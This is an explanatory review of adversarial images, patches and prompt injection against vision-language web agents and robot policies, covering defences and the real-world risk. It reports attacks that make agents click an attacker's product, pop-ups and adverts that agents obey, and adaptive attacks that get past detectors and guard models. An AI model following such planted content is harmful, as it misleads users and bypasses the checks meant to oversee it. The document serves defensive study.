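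The defence's effectiveness also depends on which copies it uses. M-Attack, one of the attacks tested, uses random crops during its own optimisation. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops in their defence, the similarity under M-Attack was 0.359, no better than the 0.360 without a defence. It was 0.707 with blur alone and 0.673 with the full mixture, but none of the attacks was optimised against the full mixture.

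A model that checks images can itself be attacked. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes altering harmless images so that Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens inputs for unsafe content, flags them. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on one set of images and 78% on another. If an agent stopped whenever such a model flagged an image, a single altered image might keep it from using a page.

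### Why WebMirage got past three other checks

Han and colleagues also tested WebMirage against three defences that examine the page, the captions or the proposed action.

| Defence | What it checks for | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 91.9% |
| WebSentinel | Suspicious content in the page's code | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency Check | Captions that contradict the agent's reading | 92.5% | 90.5% |
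| WebGuard | Actions with risky consequences | 100% | 91.9% |

WebSentinel (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) searches a page's code for places attackers often use, such as pop-ups, forms, comments and duplicated buttons. A language model then checks whether each one fits the rest of the page. In the developers' own tests, WebSentinel classified 99.1% of pages correctly.

WebSentinel caught over 99% of pages altered by WebInject, an attack that changes a whole page's pixels, by finding the script that redraws the page. Two detectors that had only a screenshot missed 99.9% and 96.4% of the same pages. A seller's altered photograph needs no such script, because the shop loads it like any other product picture.

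The Consistency Check is based on Wu and colleagues' captioning defence. It works when an attack makes a picture appear to show something else. WebMirage targets only the click, so an altered picture of a blanket can still get the caption "blanket" from every model that describes it. The check lowered the attack success rate by only 1.4 percentage points but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5.

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) rates the consequences of each action before the agent takes it. People labeled 4,939 actions from 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Following a link counts as safe, adding an item to a cart as low-risk, and posting a public review as high-risk. The best model trained on these labels rated 80% of actions correctly and caught 76% of the high-risk ones.

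Better accuracy wouldn't have helped against WebMirage, because clicking on the wrong blanket has the same risk rating as clicking on the right one. WebGuard receives the page, the action and the rating definitions, but not the user's request, so it can't tell which blanket the user would prefer. It might still pause the agent until the user approves an expensive purchase, but the user would have to notice that the agent had picked the wrong item. The 91.9% figure counts clicks on the attacker's item, so it doesn't show how often a user would catch the mistake.

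Giving the guard the user's request might not be enough either. The attacker's item usually fits the request, and the agents rarely clicked on it when it didn't. To detect the attack, the guard would have to determine that another suitable item was better, and the perturbation might mislead it too if it used the same screenshot.

### Random labels

WebMirage optimises the picture so that the model writes the label of the attacker's item, such as "A". Han and colleagues therefore tried replacing the labels at every step with random six-character codes, such as D7F3C9. There are nearly 17 million such codes, so an attacker can't prepare for each one. The agent's software records which code belongs to which element, so a correctly copied code still produces the right click.

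They tested this on 630 shopping tasks, using the SeeAct agent with five open models.

| Model | ASR, usual labels | ASR, random labels | Clean accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.5% | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 90.0% | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | 93.8% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 94.3% | 17.7% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 98.2% | 10.2% | 17.5% |
| Average | 93.8% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

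The average ASR fell by 82 percentage points, but clean accuracy fell by 84. The models apparently had trouble using the codes at all, and an agent that can't write a valid label can't click on anything, for the user or the attacker. The lower ASR therefore probably reflects the agent's failure to function rather than resistance to the attack. On LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o, the attack succeeded slightly more often than the agent completed a clean task.

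The attacker also had no chance to adapt to the defence, because Han and colleagues reused images optimised for the usual labels. WebMirage already rebuilds the labels for each simulated page, so an attacker could also generate random codes during optimisation. PRAC would need even less adjustment because it doesn't target labels.

Random labels might work better with a newer model that can copy the codes reliably. Han and colleagues suggest training models to use the labels, but leave open whether the protection would last after that training. If the ASR stayed near 12% while clean accuracy returned to nearly 100%, that would be much stronger evidence of security.

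### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack, which is optimised with knowledge of the defence, tests that defence more fairly than an attack designed for an unprotected agent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using visible pop-ups that they revised with feedback from each defence. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time across 21 combinations of agent type and defence.

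That average overstates how much adapting the pop-ups mattered, because the originals already succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences barely reduced this. Adapting had the clearest effect against a detector called SnapGuard, which held the original pop-ups to a 15.9% success rate on one type of agent, but the adapted ones succeeded 80.6% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their original pop-ups. It blocked all of them, but on the same type of agent its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. A detector for altered pictures could have the same two problems, though the study doesn't cover pixel perturbations.

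*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) largely solves the false-alarm problem for one kind of attack. Its detector scores the vectors inside an unmodified CLIP encoder and raises an alarm only if a second test on the same vectors confirms the result. It detected 99.97% of successful attacks on a CLIP image classifier and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. At that rate, if each web page had twenty normal pictures, there would be a false alarm about once every 185 pages.

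However, the attacker in those tests had a perturbation budget of 3/255 and tried to fool only the classifier. The detector's scores come from small networks on top of CLIP, so an attacker with access to those networks could compute gradients through them too and look for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector.

Xu, Luo and Liu's defence, PDA, was tested against adaptive attacks on pixels. It varies the question and leaves the image unchanged. A language model rephrases the question five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions, such as what colour an object is or where it stands. The vision-language model answers all 15. PDA then combines each group of three answers into one and takes a vote among the resulting five.

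On a standard set of questions about photographs, PDA barely changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on clean pictures (87.1%, compared with 86.2% without it). It raised accuracy under a standard attack from 44.5% to 75.4%. Xu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, optimising the perturbation over many random rephrasings, many random ways of splitting the question, or both. Accuracy under these attacks was still between 70% and 74%.

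Those attacks may not have been as strong as possible. The attack that accounted for both sources of randomness should have been the best match for the defence, but it did the least damage. Even without PDA, the model answered 39% of the questions correctly under the standard attack with a budget of 8/255. A stronger attack might also lower the figures with PDA.

PDA hasn't been tested on web agents, and voting among rephrased requests would probably do little against WebMirage. Rewording a request barely weakens that attack, so most votes would usually go to the attacker's item. Splitting the decision into questions about each item's colour, price and size might help more, because WebMirage isn't optimised to change those answers, but it would also slow the agent down. In an image classification test, the full version of PDA raised the time per picture from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds.

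## Training a robot's vision encoder to resist attacks

A company that trains its own robot policy has the policy's parameters, so it can retrain the vision encoder to tolerate altered images. Retraining doesn't change the encoder's size or structure, so the robot responds as quickly as before. Speed matters more for a robot than for a web agent, because a robot that waited several seconds before each action would fail many tasks.

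### One optimisation inside another

Adversarial fine-tuning alternates between two steps. The first holds the encoder fixed and searches for a change to the image that disturbs its output as much as possible. The second holds the altered image fixed and updates the encoder so that its output moves back towards the clean one. The updated encoder has different weaknesses, so the search starts again. For small pixel changes, one version of the problem is

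min over θ of the average over x of [ max over x′ of ‖F_θ(x′) − F_orig(x)‖² ]

Here x is a clean image and x′ is any version of it within the perturbation budget. F_orig is the original encoder, which stays frozen, and F_θ is the copy being trained. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which projected gradient descent solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the defender's. The copy is matched to the frozen original because, if it only had to match its own clean output, it could get a perfect score by giving every image the same vector.

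This is the objective of FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust CLIP*. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to keep matching altered photographs with the right category names from ImageNet. It tied the encoder to those categories and changed its vectors enough to harm VLMs that used them. FARE needs no labels, and its encoder can replace the original in a finished VLM. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about attacked photographs from 0% to 30.5%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. More recent gains have been small. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the encoder to keep each altered image close to its caption. Across four sets of questions, LLaVA's average accuracy under attack was 24.5%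 with their encoder, 23.6% with FARE's and 0.4% with the original. On clean images, it was 47.5% with their encoder, 48.1% with FARE's and 55.3% with the original.

### Training on patches

Xu and colleagues, who developed the EDPA patch attack, also designed a defence against it. They fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder to minimise

α ‖E(v) − E_orig(v)‖² + (1 − α) ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E_orig(v)‖²

where v is a clean camera image and v ⊕ δ is the same image with a patch pasted in. The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean images where it was, and the second pulls the output for patched images towards it. The researchers weighted the two equally. The rest of the policy stays the same, since it should still receive the vectors it learned to use.

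Making a strong patch takes thousands of steps, too many to repeat for every update of the encoder. Xu and colleagues instead alternate between improving the patch a little and updating the encoder a little. Occasionally they restart the patch from random noise. The encoder therefore trains on many different patches, from near-noise to fully developed ones, and can't do well by memorising a single pattern.

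The table shows average task success over the four LIBERO suites. The position-aware and action-discrepancy patches are the older attacks that target OpenVLA's movements.

| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| Position-aware | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% |
| Action-discrepancy | 2.6% | 21.7% |

After fine-tuning, a patch of random noise did almost no harm. The encoder had evidently learned to cope with an unfamiliar square in the image, but optimised patches still cut success by between 47% and 70%. Success under EDPA patches ranged from 60.6% on the Spatial suite to 8.8% on the Long suite, where longer tasks give the robot more chances to fail.

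Xu and colleagues point out that, during training, a patch may cover the object the robot needs. The second term then trains the encoder to reproduce vectors for an object that isn't visible, which they suggest could harm the encoder.

### Adding one policy's defence to another

A developer with a separate policy for each job would have to repeat this training for every policy. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (November 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a way to avoid this. They fine-tuned the encoders of some policies against EDPA, recorded how each parameter changed, and added those changes to another policy's encoder.

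For source policy i, the update is Δᵢ = θᵢ(robust) − θᵢ, which has one number for each encoder parameter. Adding it to a different encoder can make sense because both encoders began as copies of the same pretrained one, so each parameter has a counterpart in the other encoder. The two have since been trained on different tasks, however.

With several sources, the obvious approach is to add the average update, Δ̄. But averaging shrinks updates that point in different directions, so Jinquan Zhang and colleagues restore the length:

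θ_new = θ_target + r · Δ̄ / ‖Δ̄‖

Here r is the average length of the individual updates, and ‖Δ̄‖ is the length of their average.

Suppose an encoder had only two parameters, and the updates from two sources were (10, 0) and (0, 10), each with a length of 10. Their average, (5, 5), contains half of each update and has a length of about 7.07. Multiplying it by √2 gives about (7.07, 7.07), which has a length of 10 and contains 71% of each update. If the two updates had been identical, their average would already have a length of 10, and the formula would not change it.

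The real updates were much like this example. Those from the Spatial and Object suites were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.09. Their average had a length of 7.84, compared with 10.60 for the individual updates. The formula multiplied this average by 1.35.

The formula doesn't guarantee that this is the best length, but it did better than the four other multipliers tested. A multiplier of 2, which adds both updates in full, did worse than the plain average under attack and harmed performance on clean images.

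### Fixed patches and remade ones

Jinquan Zhang and colleagues tested the updates on OpenVLA-OFT policies for the Goal and Long suites, which had not been used to make the updates. They put one EDPA patch in the main camera's image and another in the wrist camera's. They optimised the "fixed" patches against the undefended policy and, for the adaptive tests, optimised new patches against each defended policy with the same number of steps. The table shows task success over 500 trials per condition.

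| Defence | Goal, no patch | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, no patch | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update alone | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average of two updates | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Rescaled average | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
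| EDPA fine-tuning on the policy itself | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

On the Long suite, fine-tuning kept the robot's success rate at 85.2% against the fixed patches, close to the 92.6% achieved without a patch. An adaptive attack, which remade the patches to target the defended model, cut this to 43.8%. With the transferred update, the success rate fell from 79.4% to 46.6%. The small difference between the two defences under adaptive attack could easily be due to chance. With either defence, the robot still succeeded more than four times as often as it did under attack without one.

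Even the adaptive figures may overstate the encoders' robustness, because the new patches used EDPA's objective, which the encoders had trained against, and an attacker could use a different one.

The transferred update requires no attack images from the new task and no further training of the encoder. But someone has to make the source updates first, and making two of them takes as much fine-tuning as defending two new policies directly. With two source updates, the method saves work only if the developer reuses them on more than two new policies.

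It also worked on π0, a flow-matching policy. Under fixed patches, π0's success rose from 49.6% to 89.8% on the Goal suite and from 32.8% to 71.4% on the Long suite. The drop in success without a patch was larger, from 81.0% to 75.8% on the Long suite.

In physical trials, Jinquan Zhang and colleagues ran π0 on a PiPER robot arm with two cameras. They tested four tasks, including opening a drawer and stacking a cube, with 100 trials for each task and condition. Each policy received updates learned on two other tasks.

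| Condition | Average task success |
|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 68.0% |
| Printed EDPA patch, no defence | 20.3% |
| Same patch, one transferred update | 27.5% |
| Same patch, two updates averaged and rescaled | 45.8% |
| Same patch, fine-tuning on the task itself | 48.5% |

The rescaled update recovered a little over half of the loss. A single update helped much less than in simulation, where the Spatial update alone had restored most of the robot's success. The trials included no harmless print for comparison. They also didn't include the defended policies without a patch, so it is unknown how much the defence harms performance in ordinary use.

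### A patch with a different objective

An encoder that resists one kind of patch may have no resistance to another. An earlier paper, *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), introduced an attack, AGSD, and a defence against it, SARF. AGSD disturbs the encoder's output, as EDPA does, but it is mainly designed to draw the policy's attention to the patch when the policy chooses an action. The robot then uses less information about the gripper and the object it should pick up.

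SARF uses two copies of the policy. The teacher is the original and receives clean images. The student receives attacked ones, and only its encoder changes during training. The training loss has three parts:

- The student's vector for each tile should point in the same direction as the teacher's.
- When the student chooses an action, it should spread its attention over the image as the teacher does.
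- In the parts of the image that matter for the instruction, the similarities between tiles should match the teacher's.

SARF differs from EDPA's defence mainly in its second part, which measures attention inside the language model. EDPA's defence measures how far the encoder's vectors have moved, but a fairly small movement could still draw a lot of attention to the patch. SARF sends the gradient from its attention measure back to the encoder, which can then learn to avoid the changes that attract attention. On the Spatial suite, task success under AGSD patches was 83.0% with all three parts and 12.5% without the attention part. Removing the first part cut task success from 85.6% to 68.4% when no patch was present.

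*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* compares the two defences, and updates transferred from each, on OpenVLA. It tests them against patches made for the undefended policy.

| Defence | Goal, no patch | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EDPA fine-tuning | 77.2% | 60.4% | 2.8% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| Update transferred from EDPA fine-tuning | 74.4% | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
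| SARF | 79.0% | 74.6% | 73.0% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| Update transferred from SARF | 76.2% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

After EDPA fine-tuning, OpenVLA had a 60.4% success rate on the Goal suite under EDPA patches but only 2.8% under AGSD patches. An attacker could get past the defence by using a different objective, even without knowing the defence existed. The transferred updates had the same strengths and weaknesses as the defences they came from.

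The 60.4% figure is uncertain because Xu and colleagues measured 26.1% for the same defence, attack and suite, and the SARF paper also gives 26.1%. The later paper doesn't explain the difference. Whichever figure is right, the protection nearly disappears under AGSD.

SARF did well even when Jinquan Zhang and colleagues remade the AGSD patches to attack it. Average success over the four suites was 71.4%, compared with 76.5% without a patch. But the remade patches kept AGSD's objective, which is to capture the same attention that SARF trains the encoder to protect. Adaptive attacks by other researchers would be a harder test, and the developers list them as future work.

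They also tested SARF on a PiPER arm with three tasks. A printed AGSD patch cut average success from 72.0% to 23.0%. With the same print in view, success was 65.0% with SARF and 40.7% with EDPA fine-tuning. They didn't remake the patch for the defended robot, so the SARF result is comparable with the fixed-patch results in simulation, not the adaptive ones. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, added a term that keeps attention steady over time and reported 67.4% success under a similar attack.

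### Checking the action while the robot runs

Other defences leave the encoder's parameters unchanged. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) changes the policy's internal vectors while it runs. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the camera image with readings from the robot's joints, which a patch can't alter. This should help against a patch that the policy mistakes for the robot's arm, because the joint readings would place the arm elsewhere.

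Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, go further and give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the pattern on the patch. CertVLA hides parts of the camera image behind blank squares called masks. The masks overlap, so wherever a small patch lies, at least one of them hides all of it. For example, masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart would hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. CertVLA doesn't know which mask hides the patch, so it compares many combinations:

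1. It covers the image with one mask and computes the policy's action.
2. It adds a second mask to that image, trying every position in turn, and computes the action each time.
3. If all these actions are close enough to the first one, the robot executes the first one. Otherwise, CertVLA starts again with a different first mask.

The patch is completely hidden in at least one of the images from step 2, so an action that passes the check is close to one that the patch couldn't have influenced. The allowed difference between the two actions depends on the pair of masks, because hiding the gripper normally changes an action more than hiding a corner of the table. CertVLA learns these tolerances from runs without an attack.

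A run gets a certificate only if every action passes. The certificate covers the actions but not the outcome, because a policy with part of its view hidden may still fail the task. To prove that the robot will complete its task, Hui Lu and colleagues also assume that every run within the tolerances succeeds, which would be hard to establish in advance for a real workplace.

The guarantee also requires the visible patch to fit inside a square of a fixed size in each camera's image. In some of the tests this square was 38 pixels wide, which covers just under 3% of a 224-pixel image and is too small for the 50-pixel patches that Xu and colleagues used. A developer can choose a larger square, but both task success and the number of certificates fell as the square grew. The limit may be a particular problem for a wrist camera, because a patch looks larger as the gripper approaches it.

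CertVLA needs a lot of computation. With the 8-by-8 grid of masks used in one test, it has to run the policy at least 66 times for each decision: once on the full image, once with the first mask, and 64 times with a second mask added. If every first mask failed only at its last check, the total would be 4,161 runs. At OpenVLA's usual speed, 66 runs in a row would take 11 seconds. Running them in parallel would help, as would a policy that plans many movements at once.

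A run can also fail to get a certificate when there is no attack. The settings in the main tests allowed this to happen in up to half of all clean runs. Lowering that share would mean accepting larger differences between actions, so each certificate would guarantee less.

The table shows average results over the four LIBERO suites under patch attacks.

| Policy | Completed the task | Completed it with a certificate |
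|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

OpenVLA's 94.0% is well above the roughly 75% it usually reaches without a patch, so the extra fine-tuning probably improved the model in other ways too.

Other patches could produce lower figures than those in the right-hand column. No patch within the size limit can get an action outside the tolerance past the check, but a different patch might make more actions fail it. When that happens, CertVLA uses the action that came closest to passing and withholds the certificate. A developer could make the robot stop instead, but an attacker could then use a patch to halt it.

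On a real robot, π0.5 completed nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with both a patch and CertVLA. Three of those six had a certificate. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be chance.

### One encoder for many systems

FARE shows that one robust encoder can protect more than one system. Schlarmann and colleagues also put the encoder they had tested in LLaVA into OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo's accuracy under attack on the same set of questions rose from 0% to 21.0%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 48.5% to 46.1%. Neither VLM needed retraining, because both had used a frozen copy of CLIP and FARE kept the new encoder's vectors close to CLIP's.

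Training a robot policy may have changed its encoder too much for such a swap. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that developers usually freeze the encoder or train it only lightly, but OpenVLA's developers found further training crucial. Replacing OpenVLA's encoder with a public robust one would lose what the encoder had learned from robot data. Adding an update to the existing encoder avoids this, but works only if both encoders have the same structure and started from the same parameters. Jinquan Zhang and colleagues made separate updates for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and did not transfer an update from one policy to another.

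Keeping an encoder interchangeable also limits how robust it can become. Malik and colleagues dropped the requirement that its vectors stay close to CLIP's. They built LLaVA around encoders already trained on attacked images and their captions at web scale, then trained the projector and language model to fit. Under strong attacks, the resulting models' accuracy at answering questions averaged 11.7 percentage points higher than that of models with swapped-in encoders. Starting with a robust encoder was essential, since an ordinary LLaVA got worse on both clean and attacked images when they trained it on attacked ones. Robot developers could start from a robust encoder too, but these experiments covered only VLMs.

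An encoder meant for both web agents and robots would also have to resist several kinds of attack. FARE trains the encoder on faint changes to a whole image. EDPA fine-tuning trains it on patches, but the encoder still failed against patches optimized for a different objective.

Retrained copies of CLIP shared some weaknesses in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, so a patch optimised against a widely used robust encoder might work on many of the systems that use it.

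## What the experiments say about deployed agents and robots

An altered image harms someone outside the laboratory only if four conditions hold. The attacker has to place the image where the agent or robot will receive it. The pattern has to survive compression, resizing, printing or poor light, and still mislead the model in use. The software then has to carry out the wrong action, and that action must not be stopped or reversed.

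Experiments rarely test every stage of an attack. Wu and colleagues started their web agents on the page with the altered picture, Han and colleagues inserted the picture through their own browser, and robot researchers put their prints in front of the camera themselves. The success rates they measured therefore apply only once an attacker has got the image in front of the agent or robot.

### One purchase

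Suppose 10,000 people ask web agents for a red blanket, and 1,000 of the agents open a page with a listing whose picture the seller has optimised against a public model. If 50 of those 1,000 agents run on that model, and the picture raises each one's chance of buying the seller's blanket by 30 percentage points after the site compresses it, the seller gains 15 sales on average.

The seller could instead attack a popular commercial model without access to its parameters. Images that Jiang and colleagues made this way raised GPT-4.1's selection rate by only seven percentage points. If 600 of the 1,000 agents ran on a model that responded the same way, the seller would gain 42 sales. All these numbers except the seven-point increase are invented, but they show how a weak attack on a widely used model can produce more sales than a strong attack on a rare one.

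Some users would have to approve the order first, and any user could return the blanket. But most would have no reason to suspect the picture, because they asked for a red blanket and got one. A malicious image patch that makes an agent run a program can do more lasting damage. For example, the program could send a password to a stranger, which can't be undone.

### One arm movement

In Huang and colleagues' laboratory, a patterned tablecloth made a robot pick up a knife in 19 of 50 trials when it was asked for a carrot. To do this in a real kitchen, an attacker would have to get into the room and lay the cloth in the camera's view, with a pattern prepared for that camera position and that policy. Even if the robot picked up the knife, it would injure someone only if they were within reach and the arm moved towards them.

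The other physical trials were further from causing an injury. The researchers recorded failed tasks, stopped arms or wrongly chosen objects, but not collisions or contact force. Their results show that a printed image can disrupt or redirect a robot, but provide little evidence of how often it would hurt someone. A failed task can still be dangerous, for instance if the robot freezes while holding a pan over a flame.

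Engineers can limit the harm without making the policy more robust. A motor controller can cap the arm's speed and stop it when it meets unexpected resistance, whatever action the policy has chosen. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives limits for both the force and the pressure of contact. A force limit chosen for a blunt gripper might not prevent a cut if the robot is holding a knife, because the same force produces 100 times as much pressure on a square millimetre of blade as on a square centimetre of gripper.

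An emergency stop button helps only if someone presses it in time. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels 50 cm in the one second a person takes to react. An automatic stop can be faster, but it shouldn't rely on the camera and encoder that the patch interferes with. A laser scanner that halts the arm when somebody steps inside a marked area would work regardless of the patch on the table.

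### The models tested and the models in use

The most successful attacks on clicks and commands used open models, many of them from 2024 or earlier. Tests on closed models are more recent, but most only measured how the model described a picture. The newest models in those tests include GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026).

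A system built on a new model can still send some requests to an older one. When an Anthropic classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1 because it seems to concern cyberattacks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a browser test in which 16% of attempts fell back to an older model. Those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

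Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that Nie and colleagues fooled with altered images. An ordinary shopping page probably wouldn't trigger the fallback, but the model a customer selects isn't always the one that processes the page.

### What developers test

Anthropic measured how often an attacker could get Fable 5.1 to follow an instruction planted in a page, file or tool result.

| Test | Scenarios | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
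|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 14 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 110 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

In every test except browsing, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.07% in the first row is two successes in 2,800 attempts.

Fable 5.1's result appears to be a large improvement within a few months, though the earlier test may have used different scenarios. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios. VentureBeat reported that in a similar test of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which corresponds to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

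The two coding rows show how much an attack success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded six times as often as the weaker one. All of its successes came through the fallback to Opus 4.8.

The zero success rate for browsing is also somewhat uncertain. If attacks could succeed in 2.7% of all comparable scenarios, a random sample of 110 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. Red teamers had developed the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not adapted them to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards.

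On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose from public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Among other developers' models, the rate was lowest for Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

None of these results measures resistance to images with adversarially optimised pixels. Some of the browser attacks reached the model through screenshots, but they used planted instructions, and the card's section on prompt injection describes no test with perturbed images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly divides its robustness chapter into jailbreaks and prompt injection, with no heading for adversarial images.

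A model that ignores planted instructions may still misjudge a picture. Anthropic has classifiers that scan for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, but a perturbation that makes the model more likely to choose a blanket contains no command. A second classifier blocks dangerous actions, not harmless ones such as clicking on a blanket.

Developers of closed models are best placed to fill this gap, because they have the parameters and could optimise pictures directly against their own models and count the wrong clicks. If a well-designed attack like this failed, an outsider without the parameters would probably fail too. If it succeeded, the developer would still need to test whether pictures optimised against public models also work.

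### Pop-ups and adverts

Many attackers can more easily write to the agent in plain language. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) drew boxes on the screen that contained a summary of the user's request, an instruction to click and the word "OK". Agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked the box in 86% of the steps in which it appeared. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

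That test assumed the attacker knew what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess the request from the rest of the screen, the click rate fell from 62–93% to 8–54%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. A fake virus warning, which doesn't require guessing the request, worked 90% of the time on an agent that used only screenshots but 1.1% of the time on an agent that also received a text outline of the page.

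In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited their attack to what an advertiser can do. Their advert contained only fixed text and a link, and they knew neither the agent's model nor the user's request. The text told the agent that the advert was blocking something it needed and that it should click "Close AD". On VisualWebArena, basic agents using GPT-4o clicked 73% to 94% of the time, and those using Claude 3.7 clicked 38% to 67%.

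The agents often resumed their tasks after clicking the advert. In one setting, GPT-4o completed 45.8% of its tasks with the advert present and 44.9% without it, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed the click. But the researchers delivered the advert through their own server, and a real advertising company might have rejected its wording. They also counted only clicks, not any harm on the page the advert led to.

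*VPI-Bench*, presented at ICLR in 2026, tests whether attacks lead to the harmful outcome. It has 306 test cases on five platforms, each with a malicious instruction visible on the page. On the most vulnerable platforms, the attacks deceived computer-use agents up to 51% of the time and browser agents up to 100%.

Readable attacks also transfer well between models. Haichuan Zhang and colleagues refined pop-ups against a small Qwen model, then tested the successful ones on two models from other companies, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. Han and colleagues' WebMirage images were much less successful across model families.

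### When an attacker would choose a faint image

Zhang, Yu and Yang argue that it hardly matters whether people can see an attack if nobody is supervising the agent, and *AdInject* makes the same argument. This is reasonable for a pop-up that only needs to work for a few minutes. But a product listing stays online for weeks, where shoppers, competitors and the site's moderators can see it, so a picture with an instruction to AI agents printed across it would invite complaints.

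A faint perturbation is also more useful when the attacker controls only a picture, or when a detector searches the page for instructions. Haichuan Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which detectors found some explicit instructions and visible perturbations but largely missed imperceptible perturbations.

Whether changing the image or the text works better also depends on the model. PRAC's perturbations worked better than a written instruction on open models, but on GPT-4.1, Jiang and colleagues had much more success rewriting the description than altering the picture. A seller trying to influence a closed model would therefore probably start with the text.

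Someone standing next to a robot has simpler options than a printed adversarial pattern, such as covering the camera or moving the object the robot needs. A pattern makes more sense if the attacker wants to leave before the fault occurs, make the fault look accidental, or get the robot to do something specific. Getting the robot to do something specific is the hardest of these without access to its policy.

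### How serious the risk is now

Security researchers have demonstrated related weaknesses in real products. In 2025, Brave Software described how faint text in a screenshot could pass instructions to the AI browser Comet, and the security company Trail of Bits hid instructions in an image so that they became readable only after an AI system shrank it. These were demonstrations rather than recorded crimes, and they used words instead of pixels optimised against an encoder.

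The attacks on web agents and robots in the research papers were also experiments. A shortage of reported incidents would be only weak evidence that such attacks are rare in deployed systems, because victims may not recognize them. Someone whose agent bought the wrong product has little reason to save the image or test it for a perturbation, and a factory may record a robot's missed grasp as an ordinary fault.

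The highest published attack success rates probably overstate today's risk. They usually come from experiments in which the attacker had the model's parameters, the agent could already do the task, and the image was certain to be in view. Several of the physical robot trials also lacked a harmless printed image for comparison.

But attackers can often change how closed models describe a picture, and the *Repeat-After-Me* attack even got GPT-5.5 to produce malicious tool calls. If developers get better at blocking readable instructions, attackers may turn to pictures, which developers have tested less.

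Agents are also working longer without supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If one page in 10,000 contained a working attack, an agent that opened 100 pages per task would encounter an attack in about 1% of tasks. Anthropic considers even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk for browser agents.

Someone using a leading commercial agent is probably still more likely to face a deceptive pop-up or a planted instruction than an altered picture. Altered pictures are a greater risk for a business that runs a public model on pages full of strangers' photographs, especially if the agent can spend money or run code without approval. For robots, the risk depends heavily on who has access to the room and what the robot handles. A policy that rarely fails but works with knives beside people may be more dangerous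 than one that often fails when sorting towels.
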